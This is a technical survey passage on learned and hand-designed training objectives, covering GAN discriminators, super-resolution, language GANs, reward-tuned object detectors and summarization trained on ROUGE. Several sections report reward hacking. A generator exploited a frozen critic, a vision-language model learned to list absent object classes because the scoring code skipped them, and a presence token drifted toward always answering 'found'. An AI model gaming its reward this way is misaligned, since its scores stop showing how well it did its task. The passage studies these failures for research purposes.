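The ideal score therefore depends only on how common x is among real examples compared with outputs, so human taste can influence this objective only through the choice of examples. If the real examples are holiday snapshots, tilted horizons and red eyes raise an image's score, and a photograph better than any snapshot is easy to identify as generated.

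The ideal discriminator also responds to a lack of variety. Suppose half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, but the generator makes only flawless pictures of cats. Each cat then scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3, and a dog would score 1. The generator would score higher by making dogs, but it may switch to dogs entirely, after which the discriminator learns to give cats higher scores. Researchers call this lack of variety mode collapse.

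*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) defines realism by how well an ideal discriminator can tell generated images from real ones. If an observer is equally likely to see a real or a generated image, the best possible rate of correct answers is ½ + ½ · TV, where TV is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the cat example, TV is 0.5, so the best observer is right 75% of the time. When the distributions match, TV is 0 and the observer can only guess.

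### SRGAN

Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016), in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, added this signal to fourfold super-resolution. Their system, SRGAN, minimizes

feature loss + 0.001 × (−log D(output))

where the feature loss compares the output with the original in a late layer of a VGG network. The weight of 0.001 says little about the relative influence of the two terms, because they have different units. They first trained the generator on squared error alone for a million updates, since starting the contest from scratch risked a bad solution. Then they alternated single updates of the generator and the discriminator.

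Twenty-six people rated the results from 1 to 5, after seeing crude pixel enlargements as examples of 1 and originals as examples of 5. On Set14, a standard collection of 14 test images, the average scores and PSNR were:

| Training loss | PSNR (decibels) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 28.49 | 2.98 |
| Features from an early layer | 27.19 | 3.15 |
| Squared error + adversarial | 26.92 | 3.43 |
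| Features from an early layer + adversarial | 26.44 | 3.57 |
| Features from a late layer + adversarial (SRGAN) | 26.02 | 3.72 |

Ratings rise down the table while PSNR falls. Adding the adversarial loss to squared error raised the rating by 0.45, while replacing squared error with early features raised it by 0.17. On a smaller set of five images, no loss was clearly rated best. In the largest test, on the 100 photographs of BSD100, raters gave SRGAN 3.56, the same generator trained on squared error 2.29, ordinary interpolation 1.47 and the originals 4.46. SRGAN's PSNR there was 25.16, below interpolation's 25.94.

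The raters scored the versions in random order, with the original mixed in among them. They had little basis for marking down a detail that was plausible but wrong, so the ratings measure realism much more than accuracy.

### Realism against accuracy

Blau and Michaeli proved that realism and accuracy conflict under any distance measure, not just PSNR. They measure accuracy by distortion, the average distance between each output and its original, and realism by the perceptual gap, the distance between the distribution of outputs and that of real images. A system that outputs random natural photographs regardless of the input has a perceptual gap of zero but very high distortion.

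Let P(D) be the smallest perceptual gap that any restoration method can reach with distortion at most D. The theorem states that P(D) never increases as D grows, and that the curve is convex if the distance between distributions is (as the common ones are). The proof takes two steps:

- Raising the limit D only adds to the permitted methods, so the best gap among them cannot get worse.
- Take the best method at distortion D₁ and the best at D₂, and for each image toss a coin to decide which to use. The mixture's distortion is the average of D₁ and D₂. Its outputs are a mixture of the two distributions, and convexity keeps its gap at or below the average of the two gaps. The best method at that distortion does at least as well, so the curve lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points.

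This alone would allow a flat curve, where the most accurate method is already perfectly realistic. But a separate theorem shows that if the damage destroys information and a single method is the most accurate, arbitrarily small changes to the images or the damage can break the match between its outputs and real images. The results also apply to feature distances such as VGG's, although Blau and Michaeli found a milder conflict between accuracy and realism for measures that capture what an image depicts. They plotted 16 super-resolution algorithms, and none combined low distortion with high realism under any of six distortion measures.

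A method can produce perfectly realistic images with at most double the minimum squared error, which lowers PSNR by about 3 decibels at most. Suppose a method picks one of the possible originals at random, in proportion to its probability given the damaged input. Its outputs are then distributed exactly like real images. The pick and the true original are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared difference between them is twice that distribution's variance. The most accurate method outputs the average of the possible originals, and its expected squared error equals the variance.

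The exact cost has a simple form, which Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, credit to a 2021 paper by Dror Freirich and others. It turns the question round and gives the lowest squared error D for a permitted gap P:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

Here D* is the lowest possible squared error and P* is the perceptual gap of the method that reaches it. The gap is the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance the outputs would have to move to match the distribution of real images.

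If D* = 1 and P* = 0.8, accepting the full gap of 0.8 leaves the error at 1. Reducing the gap to 0.3 raises the error to 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, and removing it raises the error to 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. The added error grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so the first reductions add little. Halving the gap to 0.4 adds 0.16, a quarter of what removing it adds. The best method at any intermediate gap outputs a weighted average of two images, the blurry minimum-error output and the output of the most accurate method with no gap. At P = 0.3, the blurry output has weight 0.375 and the other has weight 0.625.

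An adversarial loss is one way to choose a point on this curve. Minimizing distortion + λ × adversarial loss approximates the constrained problem, and each λ corresponds to some limit on distortion. Blau and Michaeli trained denoisers for handwritten digits, with a separate training run for each λ. As λ rose from 0 to 0.3, the outputs went gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. Zilberstein and colleagues trained one model, without a discriminator, and moved along the tradeoff by changing one input when running it. They proved that this follows the optimal curve exactly for a simple Gaussian distribution, and observed similar behaviour on photographs of faces.

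### Convincing invented detail

A restored image can look real and still be wrong. If a number plate is too blurred to read, a model trained with squared error produces a grey smear, which shows that information is missing. An adversarial loss penalizes the smear because such smears are rare in real photographs, and it favours a crisp digit even when the input doesn't determine which digit it was. Ledig and colleagues warned in 2016 that methods which hallucinate detail might be less suitable for medical imaging or surveillance.

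In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) prove that the errors of a perfectly realistic restoration have at least twice the inherent uncertainty of the task. They measure uncertainty by entropy power, the variance of a Gaussian with the same entropy. The inherent uncertainty is the entropy power of the original given the damaged input, which no method can reduce. Their standard of realism is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's, because the outputs must match the possible originals for each input, not just real images overall.

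Making restorations realistic need not reduce their accuracy by more than 3 decibels, but it must add at least as much uncertainty as the lower bound from Cohen and colleagues. Neither bound is specific to adversarial training, so a diffusion model that produces equally realistic restorations is subject to the same limits.

### Why the method did not carry over to text

A language model samples discrete tokens, so the discriminator's gradient cannot reach the model's parameters. Some researchers replaced the tokens with continuous approximations, but most treated the discriminator's score as a reward and used a policy gradient, as SeqGAN did in 2017. Theyked adversarial training to avoid exposure bias, a mismatch between ordinary training and generation. Ordinary language-model training maximizes likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to real text, and the model predicts each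 token from real preceding words. When it generates text, it predicts from its own words, and early mistakes may compound. Adversarial training avoids this mismatch because the model learns from its own outputs.

The first papers reported better text than likelihood training produced, but most measured only quality. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues used a setting called temperature to show that quality scores alone meant little. Dividing a language model's token scores by a temperature below 1, before they are converted to probabilities, makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, an 80–20 choice between two tokens becomes 94–6. The text becomes safer and more repetitive without further training.

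One common test used artificial text from a fixed random network, so researchers could compute exactly how probable a model's outputs were under that network. Lower scores are better and mean the outputs were more probable. SeqGAN reported 8.74, and the best of three later GANs scored 6.91. A likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at normal temperature and 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4. The same model got the best score in the comparison, 4.58, at a temperature of 0.001, where it produces the same sequence over and over.

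Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text from each model at many temperatures and compared the resulting curves of quality against diversity. To give the GANs a fair chance, they built one that combined improvements from several papers and tried 300 configurations of it, and a sixth as many of the likelihood model. On both the artificial data and news sentences, likelihood training was better than every policy-gradient GAN at every level of diversity. Cooperative training, which avoids policy gradients, tied with likelihood training on the artificial data but did worse on the news sentences.

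Some of the news results used BLEU, the share of short word sequences in the output that also occur in real text, and self-BLEU, which compares a model's outputs with one another and is high when they repeat. For sequences of up to five words, the likelihood model at a temperature of 0.8 had a BLEU of 0.32 and a self-BLEU of 0.41. LeakGAN, a strong adversarial model, was worse on both, at 0.27 and 0.51. Real news text had a BLEU of 0.23, so the models' higher scores cannot mean that their writing was better than real news. The comparison also used scores from separately trained language models, which gave the same ranking, but it did not use human raters.

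The apparent gains seem to have come from likelihood training and from less varied output. The best GANs had a lot of likelihood training beforehand and the smallest learning rates, so adversarial training had barely changed them. The variety of the generator's output also dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, much as it would at a lower sampling temperature.

### Training a language GAN from scratch

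If the trouble lay in noisy gradients, better engineering might fix it. de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, removed the likelihood training altogether. Their model, ScratchGAN, differs from earlier ones mainly in three ways:

- The discriminator scores the text after every token, not just at the end. Early in training whole sentences are obviously fake, so a single final score would teach the generator almost nothing.
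- Very large batches average out the noise in the policy gradient. This helped most.
- Regularization keeps the discriminator from memorizing the training text.

None of ScratchGAN's 50 training runs, each with a different random seed, diverged or collapsed. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues measured the distance between the embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) of generated and real news sentences, where lower is better. ScratchGAN scored 0.015, slightly better than the likelihood model, while an earlier design without likelihood training scored 0.084.

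ScratchGAN did much worse than the likelihood model on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. The likelihood model's perplexity was 42, meaning that it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely words. ScratchGAN's was 154 and a random model's was 5,725. Perplexity favours the likelihood model, which was trained to minimize it, but a gap this large also suggests that ScratchGAN gives too little probability to many things people write. Its sentences were new, though not always grammatical or coherent. In 2019, adversarial training could therefore produce a working language model, but it took more computation than likelihood training and had no clear advantage.

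### What likelihood training already does

A short calculation explains why a gain was unlikely. Suppose the reward for a text x is p(x)/q(x), its probability in real text divided by its probability under the model. The policy gradient is then

E over q [ (p/q) · slope of log q ] = E over p [ slope of log q ]

because the q in the average cancels the q in the denominator. The right-hand side is the gradient of likelihood training. An ideal discriminator supplies this very reward, since D/(1 − D) = p/q. With it, adversarial training would estimate from noisy samples a gradient that likelihood training computes directly from real text. ScratchGAN uses the reward 2D − 1, which stays between −1 and 1. The limit steadies training, but it also caps the reward for text that the model neglects, which may account for some of the high perplexity.

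Real discriminators are not ideal. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, extend the argument to any discriminator that does better than chance. Let f(x) be a score from 0 to 1 for how fake a text looks, and suppose that its average on the model's outputs exceeds its average on the training text by a. Define a new model that gives less probability to suspicious texts:

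q′(x) = q(x) · exp(−a · f(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. They prove that the new model's average log-loss on the training text, meaning −log q, is lower by at least a²/2. A discriminator with an advantage of 0.2, which is right 60% of the time, therefore reveals an available improvement of at least 0.02. The simplest case is a model that only knows word frequencies. If its output contains "the" too rarely, a discriminator can notice and training can raise the frequency, but counting words in the training text gives the right answer at once.

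Adding the discriminator to a neural language model amounts to building a somewhat larger network with a higher likelihood, which we could have trained by likelihood in the first place. Computing Z over all possible texts is infeasible, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also give a version that compares one next token at a time. They show that repeating it reaches near-indistinguishability in polynomial time.

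The argument requires models about as expressive as the discriminators. Its proponents give the counterexample of a model that treats all human ages from 0 to some maximum m as equally likely. Maximizing likelihood sets m to 119, the age of the oldest living person at the time, because any lower maximum gives that person probability zero. The resulting model puts about 17% of people above 100, an error a discriminator would immediately detect. A lower m would produce more realistic ages. Small language models had a similar problem because they had to spread probability over text they could not model well. An adversarial loss could help most in that situation, and its advantage shrank as models grew.

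The argument also requires a model whose probabilities are easy to compute. Language models provide them, but the image generators in GANs do not, so likelihood was never as easy to use there. And the argument concerns only resemblance to real text. A model whose output was indistinguishable from internet text would also reproduce the internet's bad summaries, and neither likelihood nor a discriminator trained on the same text corrects that.

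### Discriminators for diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the usual image generators, but discriminators are still useful for training diffusion models. One use is distillation, which trains a fast model to match a slow one. Squared error would blur the fast model's images, and an adversarial loss penalizes the blur. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites three methods from 2024 (ADD, LADD and DMD2) that use adversarial objectives to produce high-quality images in far fewer steps.

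*FAIL* uses a discriminator as the reward for improving an already trained generator. Ma and colleagues collected 13,000 images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one per prompt, and fine-tuned the open generator FLUX.1-dev to produce similar images. The discriminator, built from a small vision-language model, takes the prompt and the image as input and learns to tell Gemini's images from FLUX's. Gemini is the better model, so its images serve as the "real" examples and set the standard of quality, and nobody has to compare pairs of images. However, the generator can also learn Gemini's biases.

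### Moving and fixed critics

A fixed critic makes the same mistakes throughout training, so once the generator starts producing a kind of bad image that the critic overrates, it can keep producing more. A discriminator that is still being updated is trained on those images in the next batch, labelled as generated, and learns to score them lower. For the same reason, the ProxIQA compressor kept updating its imitation of a quality measure. Such updates correct only flaws that distinguish the outputs from the examples, not flaws that the examples share.

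In a fairly direct test in *FAIL*, Ma and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on images from Gemini and FLUX, froze it, and optimized FLUX against it. UniGen-Bench measures how well images follow prompts, and HPSv3 is a network that predicts human preferences.

| Training signal | Steps | UniGen-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation of the examples | – | 58.2 | 9.28 |
| Fixed critic, reward gradient | 50 | 59.8 | 10.18 |
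| Fixed critic, reward gradient | 400 | 58.0 | 8.90 |
| Fixed critic, policy gradient | 50 | 55.8 | 8.03 |
| Moving critic, reward gradient | 400 | 62.2 | 10.82 |
| Moving critic, reward gradient | 800 | 63.4 | 11.17 |
| Moving critic, policy gradient | 400 | 64.8 | 11.41 |
| No critic: example preferred to current output | 400 | 62.8 | 10.73 |

With the fixed critic, the reward kept rising while the other measures fell, a sign of reward hacking. With the moving critic, those measures continued to improve. The method in the last row has no learned critic and treats each Gemini image as better than FLUX's current attempt, yet it did about as well as the moving critic with a reward gradient after the same number of steps. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing the examples with fresh outputs, with or without a discriminator.

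A second experiment gives weaker evidence. Optimizing FLUX against a frozen HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score to 12.21, and the model scored 58.5 on UniGen-Bench. Adding the discriminator raised these scores to 12.94 and 60.9. Ma and colleagues describe the first result as reward hacking that the discriminator prevented. But direct imitation scored no higher than 58.5 on UniGen-Bench, so training with the frozen reward alone seems to have missed a possible improvement more than it harmed the model.

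A critic that keeps updating is harder to exploit than a fixed one, but also harder to train against. In the simplest example, the real data are always 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the critic rates the fakeness of x as w · x. The generator lowers θ · w and the critic raises it. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 simultaneously, θ² + w² grows by exactly 1% per step, so after 100 steps the pair is 64% farther from the solution, θ = w = 0, than at the start. If they take turns, the growth stops, but the pair still circles the solution without reaching it. A fixed critic cannot cause this, because the target it sets does not move.

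Practical experience supports this. Ledig and colleagues found deeper versions of SRGAN harder to train, and Caccia and colleagues report that most published code for language GANs was prone to extreme mode collapse. de Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried training the generator against a simple discriminator first and a complex one later, but this failed. They suspect that the two networks must develop together to stay evenly matched.

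In *FAIL*, the policy-gradient version learned fastest and nearly reached its best quality within 50 steps, but it collapsed after about 450. The reward-gradient version was still improving at 2,000. One would expect the opposite if training with reward gradients always led a model to exploit a critic's weaknesses sooner. But the reward-gradient version was more sensitive to the choice of critic. Across three kinds of discriminator, its HPSv3 scores ranged from 10.28 to 12.35, while the policy-gradient version's ranged only from 11.30 to 11.41.

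The policy-gradient version also works on tokens. Ma and colleagues applied it to X-Omni, which generates images as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model writes text. Its UniGen-Bench score rose from 28.3 to 41.4 with direct imitation and to 54.2 with the discriminator. Discrete outputs therefore don't rule out adversarial training, at least when a capable model needs only fine-tuning. But the reported scores measure quality and prompt-following, not diversity, and the same omission made early language GANs look better than they were.

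## Object detectors trained on their evaluation score

Perceptual and adversarial losses have usable gradients, but it is hard to tell exactly what they reward. The standard scores for object detection are easier to understand, since they are short procedures that anyone can follow by hand, but their gradient is zero almost everywhere. A detector lists the objects in a picture and gives each one a class, a tight rectangular box and usually a confidence. People have drawn the correct boxes on the training pictures, so a program can score any output.

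### Average precision and panoptic quality

Both standard scores use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't touch have an IoU of 0. Henderson and Ferrari (2016), in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision*, describe how to compute average precision for one class:

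1. Sort the detector's boxes from all test images by confidence.
2. Match each box to the true object it overlaps most, if their IoU exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.
3. Count the most confident box on each object as correct and all other boxes as false.
4. Go down the list. After each box, compute precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far).
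5. Replace each precision with the highest precision at that recall or any higher one, and take the area under the curve.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over classes. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, it also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

Suppose the test images contain two cats, and the detector returns a correct box with confidence 0.9, a false one with 0.8 and a correct one with 0.7. Precision is 1 up to 50% recall and 2/3 from there to 100%, so average precision is 0.83. Lowering the false box's confidence to 0.71 doesn't change average precision, but lowering it to 0.69 ranks that box last, and average precision jumps to 1. Similarly, moving a box changes the score only when its IoU crosses a threshold.

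Panoptic quality scores a division of the whole image into labelled segments. For each class it is

(sum of IoU over matched segments) / (matched + ½ · extra + ½ · missed)

and the final score is the average over classes. Three matched segments with IoUs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, one extra segment and one missed segment give 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. The IoUs can change gradually, but the matching and the counts change in jumps. A gradient could therefore improve a segment that already matches, but it could not add a missed one or remove a duplicate.

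### Engineered substitutes

*Searching Parameterized AP Loss for Object Detection* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that most detectors train on two smooth losses, one for the class and one for the box, instead of on average precision. These losses do not penalize some faults that average precision does, and researchers have found several ways to compensate.

Some detectors classify about 100,000 candidate locations per image, nearly all of them background. The usual classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the detector gives the right answer. Each easy background location adds little, but together they can outweigh the objects. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, added a factor that shrinks the loss for easy cases:

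−(1 − p)^γ · log p

Suppose an image has 100,000 background locations with p = 0.99 and ten difficult objects with p = 0.1. Under the usual loss, the background contributes about 1,005 to the total and the objects 23. With γ = 2, the background contributes 0.1 and the objects 19. Lin and colleagues found that other formulas with a similar shape work equally well, which suggests that the benefit comes from correcting the imbalance rather than from approximating average precision.

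A set-based matching loss penalizes duplicate detections. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that always makes the same number of predictions, far more than most images have objects. For each training image, an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of predictions with true objects that has the smallest total error in class and position. The loss then trains each paired prediction to match its object and each unpaired one to output "no object". A second box on the same cat is left unpaired, so it raises the loss. The pairing is discrete, but the loss is smooth as long as the pairing stays fixed.

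Chen, Saxena and colleagues (2021) changed the training data in *Pix2seq*. Their model outputs boxes as a sequence of tokens and is trained by likelihood, like a language model. It tended to stop before listing every object, and making the end token less likely produced false and duplicate boxes. They therefore added shifted copies of real boxes and random boxes to the training sequences, and trained the model to label them as noise. The model could then keep generating boxes up to a maximum length and rank them by its class probabilities.

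Henderson and Ferrari trained a detector on average precision itself, using a substitute for its gradient. The score changes only when a correct box and a false one swap places in the ranking. For each box, they found the nearest such swaps above and below its confidence, and divided the change in the score by the distance to the swap. Their detector was about as good as one trained on the usual classification loss. With the larger of their two networks and training sets, it scored 62.5, compared with 63.5 for the usual loss. They suggest it did no better partly because only about 20% of the confidences received any gradient, and partly because average precision over a small batch of images is a noisy and biased estimate of average precision over all of them.

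Another option is to replace the jumps with smooth functions. *Bucketed Ranking-based Losses for Efficient Training of Object Detectors* (2024) writes precision at a correct box as its rank among the correct boxes divided by its rank among all boxes. Each rank is a count of yes-or-no comparisons. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), which concerns image similarity, replaces each comparison with the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ)), where Δ is the difference between two scores. A smaller τ follows the true evaluation score more closely but makes the curve steeper, so fewer pairs have a useful slope. Tao and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the replacement functions, and the result beat handmade losses on three detectors.

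*MetricOpt* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) adds 128 adjustable parameters to a trained detector, then trains a small network to predict the detector's score from them. Tuning with this network for 200 steps raised average precision on Pascal VOC, an older test collection, from 74.2 to 77.8 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. A detector already trained on a smoothed version of average precision improved less, from 75.7 to 78.3.

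### Using the score as a reward

Susano Pinto and colleagues used a policy gradient instead of a substitute gradient. Like Pix2seq, their detector outputs each box as tokens for four coordinates, each rounded to one of 1,000 values, followed by a class and a confidence. They first used likelihood training to make it imitate human annotations, for 400,000 steps on Objects365, a large detection dataset, and 10,000 on COCO. They then tuned it with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. For each image, they sampled two lists of boxes from the model and used the second list's reward as the baseline for the first.

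Because this baseline comes from the same image, it adjusts for the number of objects in that image. Suppose a typical list gets a reward of 20 on a crowded street and 1 on a portrait. With a constant baseline of 10, training would reinforce almost any list for the street and discourage almost any list for the portrait.

Average precision and panoptic quality are computed over a whole set of images, so they can't be split into rewards for single images. Susano Pinto and colleagues instead used simpler rewards that they expected to rise and fall with the official scores. The table also includes their experiment on colouring black-and-white photographs.

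| Goal | Reward for one image | Tuning steps | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Objects found − 0.3 × duplicate boxes | 100,000 | 54.4 → 68.4 |
| Average precision | Recall reward, averaged over IoU ranges and weighted by class | 100,000 | 39.2 → 54.3 |
| Panoptic quality | Sum of matched IoUs − 0.3 × unmatched segments | 30,000 | 43.1 → 46.1 |
| Colourfulness | Share of vivid pixels × variety of hues | 1,000 | 0.41 → 1.79 |

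A list that finds four objects and marks three of them twice earns 4 − 0.9 = 3.1. The recall reward does not penalize a box on empty background. Such a box also does little harm to average precision if its confidence is low, because it then ranks near the end. To improve average precision, Susano Pinto and colleagues therefore added an ordinary supervised loss that trains the model to predict the IoU of each box it has sampled, and used the prediction as the box's confidence. Part of the gain in average precision may come from this loss rather than the policy gradient.

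The 15-point rise also reflects a weak starting point, since plain likelihood training doesn't address early stopping or ranking. A fairer comparison is with Pix2seq, which scored 47.1 with the same size of image encoder and 50.0 with a larger one. The tuned model's 54.3 is still clearly better, but its reward stage alone took more than 200 passes through COCO's training images, while Chen and colleagues say 20 to 60 are enough for theirs. In panoptic segmentation, the tuned model slightly outscored a version of the original that worked at much higher resolution, 46.1 to 45.8.

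The method needed no new human labels, but scoring two lists for each of 256 images per step over 100,000 steps took about 51 million reward queries. This is manageable when a query only compares rectangles. For panoptic quality, each query also required running a network that turns the model's 256 tokens into a full image of segments. Generating the outputs took a lot of compute too, because the model produces one token at a time, whereas likelihood training processes a whole known sequence at once.

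### Why the model needs to be good already

Four coordinates with 1,000 possible values each allow a trillion combinations, so an untrained model would almost never predict a box that matches an object. Both sampled lists would then score zero, and with no difference between their scores, the model would learn nothing. Training on likelihood first produces a model whose samples are often partly right, so their scores differ.

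Susano Pinto and colleagues studied this in image captioning, where the reward was CIDEr, a formula that measures the overlap between a caption and several human ones. Before tuning, fewer than 5% of the model's captions had an expected reward above 125. Afterwards, more than half did. But the untuned model could already produce very good captions, which appeared when the researchers drew over 100 per image. Selecting the most probable caption did not find them. Even out of 10,000 samples, it scored much worse than a typical caption from the tuned model. Tuning thus mostly made the model produce good captions often instead of rarely.

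### A formula for colourfulness

Models trained to colourize images by maximizing likelihood often produce faded colours. Susano Pinto and colleagues wrote a formula for vividness and trained a model on it. The first part is the share of pixels with a² + b² > 10, where a and b are the colour coordinates of Lab colour space, both zero for grey. The second part is the entropy of the hues, sorted into seven bins, which is highest when all seven are equally common. After 1,000 steps of this training, the share of vivid pixels had risen from 0.46 to 0.97 and the entropy from 1.03 to 1.84.

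The formula doesn't check whether colours suit the objects in an image. It gives the highest score to an image with no grey pixels and equal amounts of seven hues. A correctly coloured photograph of a snowfield would score close to zero, and painting the snow in rainbow stripes would raise its score. Susano Pinto and colleagues found the results more appealing and published examples, but they collected no human ratings. The images probably stayed plausible because the model started from realistic colours and the tuning was short, with a very small learning rate. The experiment shows that a few lines of code can shift a model's style, but it is weak evidence that the formula measures taste.

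They also warn about reward hacking and note that even an established metric may not match what users need. In their detection and segmentation runs, the simplified rewards, computed on single images, rose together with the official scores. This supports training on the simplified rewards, but it doesn't show that the official scores measure usefulness. For a robot, they suggest rewarding the vision model for successful grasps instead.

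### Checkable visual rewards since 2025

Researchers now apply similar rewards to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Most use GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

The reward for an incomplete answer depends on how the formula combines the IoUs of the boxes. *Visual-RFT* (2025) and its successor *Visual-RFT++* (2026) use the average IoU of the boxes in the answer. By itself, this term ignores missed objects. In a picture of four dogs, a single box with an IoU of 0.9 earns 0.9. *TARS* (2026) divides the total IoU by the number of predicted or true boxes, whichever is larger, so the same answer earns 0.225.

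*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used average precision as the reward. The official COCO code skips any class that does not appear in the images it is scoring. This makes little difference on the full test set, where every class appears somewhere. But on a single training image, boxes for absent classes were not penalized, and the model learned to write long lists of them. Its mAP on a subset of COCO fell from 14.2 before training to 11.8. Shen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by the number of true boxes divided by the number of predicted ones whenever the model predicted too many. This raised mAP to 21.1, compared with 18.5 for supervised training.

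Reward tuning can take far less data and compute than the supervised training it follows. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, first trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 22 million examples, using 64 GPUs for eight days. They then tuned it on 66,000 of those examples, using 8 GPUs for one day. The reward was an F1 score, which balances precision and recall, computed from IoUs. On COCO, F1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 68.2 to 72.0, mostly through better precision. At a threshold of 0.95, it rose only from 15.8 to 15.9. The tuning therefore seems to have removed bad boxes more than it tightened good ones.

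Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, separated the effect of the reward from that of the data. Their reward subtracts 1 for each missed object and 0.3 for each false detection. On crowded scenes with up to 500 objects, training with this reward raised F1 from about 72 to 80.5, while ordinary training on the same new images raised it to 77.3. Without a clean-up step, 35% of the original model's segments were redundant, compared with 46% after ordinary training and 3% after training with the reward. They also tried weighting each match by its IoU, as Susano Pinto and colleagues had done, but found no consistent benefit.

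In one version of this training, the model writes a token indicating whether the requested object is present before it lists objects. Every image in the reward stage contained the requested object, so training kept reinforcing "found". On a test that included images without the object, F1 rose from 67.0 to 73.3, but the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the truth fell from 0.60 to 0.39. Excluding the presence token from the policy gradient brought the correlation back to 0.62.

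## Summaries trained on ROUGE and on human comparisons

ROUGE, the standard hand-designed metric for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Overlap scores suit object detection because any two correct boxes around a dog are nearly identical, but two good summaries of the same article may share few words. This makes summarization a clear test of a hand-designed objective against a learned one.

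### What ROUGE counts

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, compares a summary with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts the words they share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share. ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Papers usually report an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall (the count divided by the reference's length) and precision (the count divided by the summary's length).

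Suppose the reference is "The tenant sued the landlord over the broken heating", and two models summarize the same article:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord sued the tenant over the broken heating. | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| A renter took the building's owner to court because the radiators failed. | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The first summary reverses who sued whom, but it uses exactly the reference's words. The second is accurate and shares only the word "the".

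Such accidents partly cancel out over thousands of articles, so average ROUGE scores can rank whole systems fairly well. Reinforcement learning needs a score that can rank summaries of the same article, which is harder. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested ROUGE on this using ratings that Arun Chaganty and others had collected. Five crowd workers had rated each summary from −1 to 1, with five summaries for each of 500 news articles. The rank correlation between the average rating and ROUGE was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the top two for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries that ROUGE identified as good met that standard.

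### Training on ROUGE directly

Because ROUGE has no usable slope, researchers trained on it with policy gradients. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and others did so in 2015, and by 2018 it was common. The gains were small even on ROUGE. Böhm and colleagues list four ROUGE-trained systems from 2018 that scored 36.6 to 37.8 on ROUGE-L, and three systems from the same year that used ordinary supervised training and scored 35.9 to 38.0. Romain Paulus and others had reported in 2017 that a higher ROUGE score did not reliably mean a better summary.

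Other handwritten rewards did little better. Kristjan Arumae and Fei Liu rewarded summaries that let a reader fill in words missing from the reference. People could fill in the words, but they rated the summaries no higher than those of the best supervised system. Wojciech Kryscinski and others rewarded summaries for using words that were not in the article, and their system scored below existing ones on both ROUGE and human ratings.

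### A reward learned from 2,500 summaries

Böhm and colleagues used the 2,500 rated summaries to train a reward instead. BERT, a pretrained language network, turned the article and the summary into lists of numbers, and a small network on top turned those into one score. They kept BERT fixed because they had so little data. Fitting the score to pairs of summaries with the Bradley–Terry formula worked slightly better than predicting the ratings directly. On articles held out from training, the score's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.51, and 56% of the summaries classed as good by the reward were also good according to the human ratings. The reward needs no reference summary, so it can score a summary of any article.

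Böhm and colleagues then took a summarizer built by Yen-Chun Chen and Mohit Bansal, which picks sentences from an article and rephrases them, and retrained the sentence picker on the learned reward instead of ROUGE-L. The average human rating, on a scale from 1 to 3, rose from 1.75 to 2.20, while ROUGE-L fell from 38.5 to 37.5. Six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE-trained version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the retrained version. The test was small, with three people rating summaries of 20 articles, and the learned reward was also helped by an added rule that stopped each summary at 1.2 times the reference's length.

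Neither version was reliably accurate. In one article, Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after Floyd Mayweather had been late, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Neither reward was used to train the part that rephrases sentences, so the experiment can't show whether a learned reward would have prevented the error.

### Collecting 65,000 comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea at a much larger scale, with language models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They worked mainly with Reddit posts, whose writers often add a short summary marked "TL;DR". After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. More than half of the posts came from a forum about relationships.

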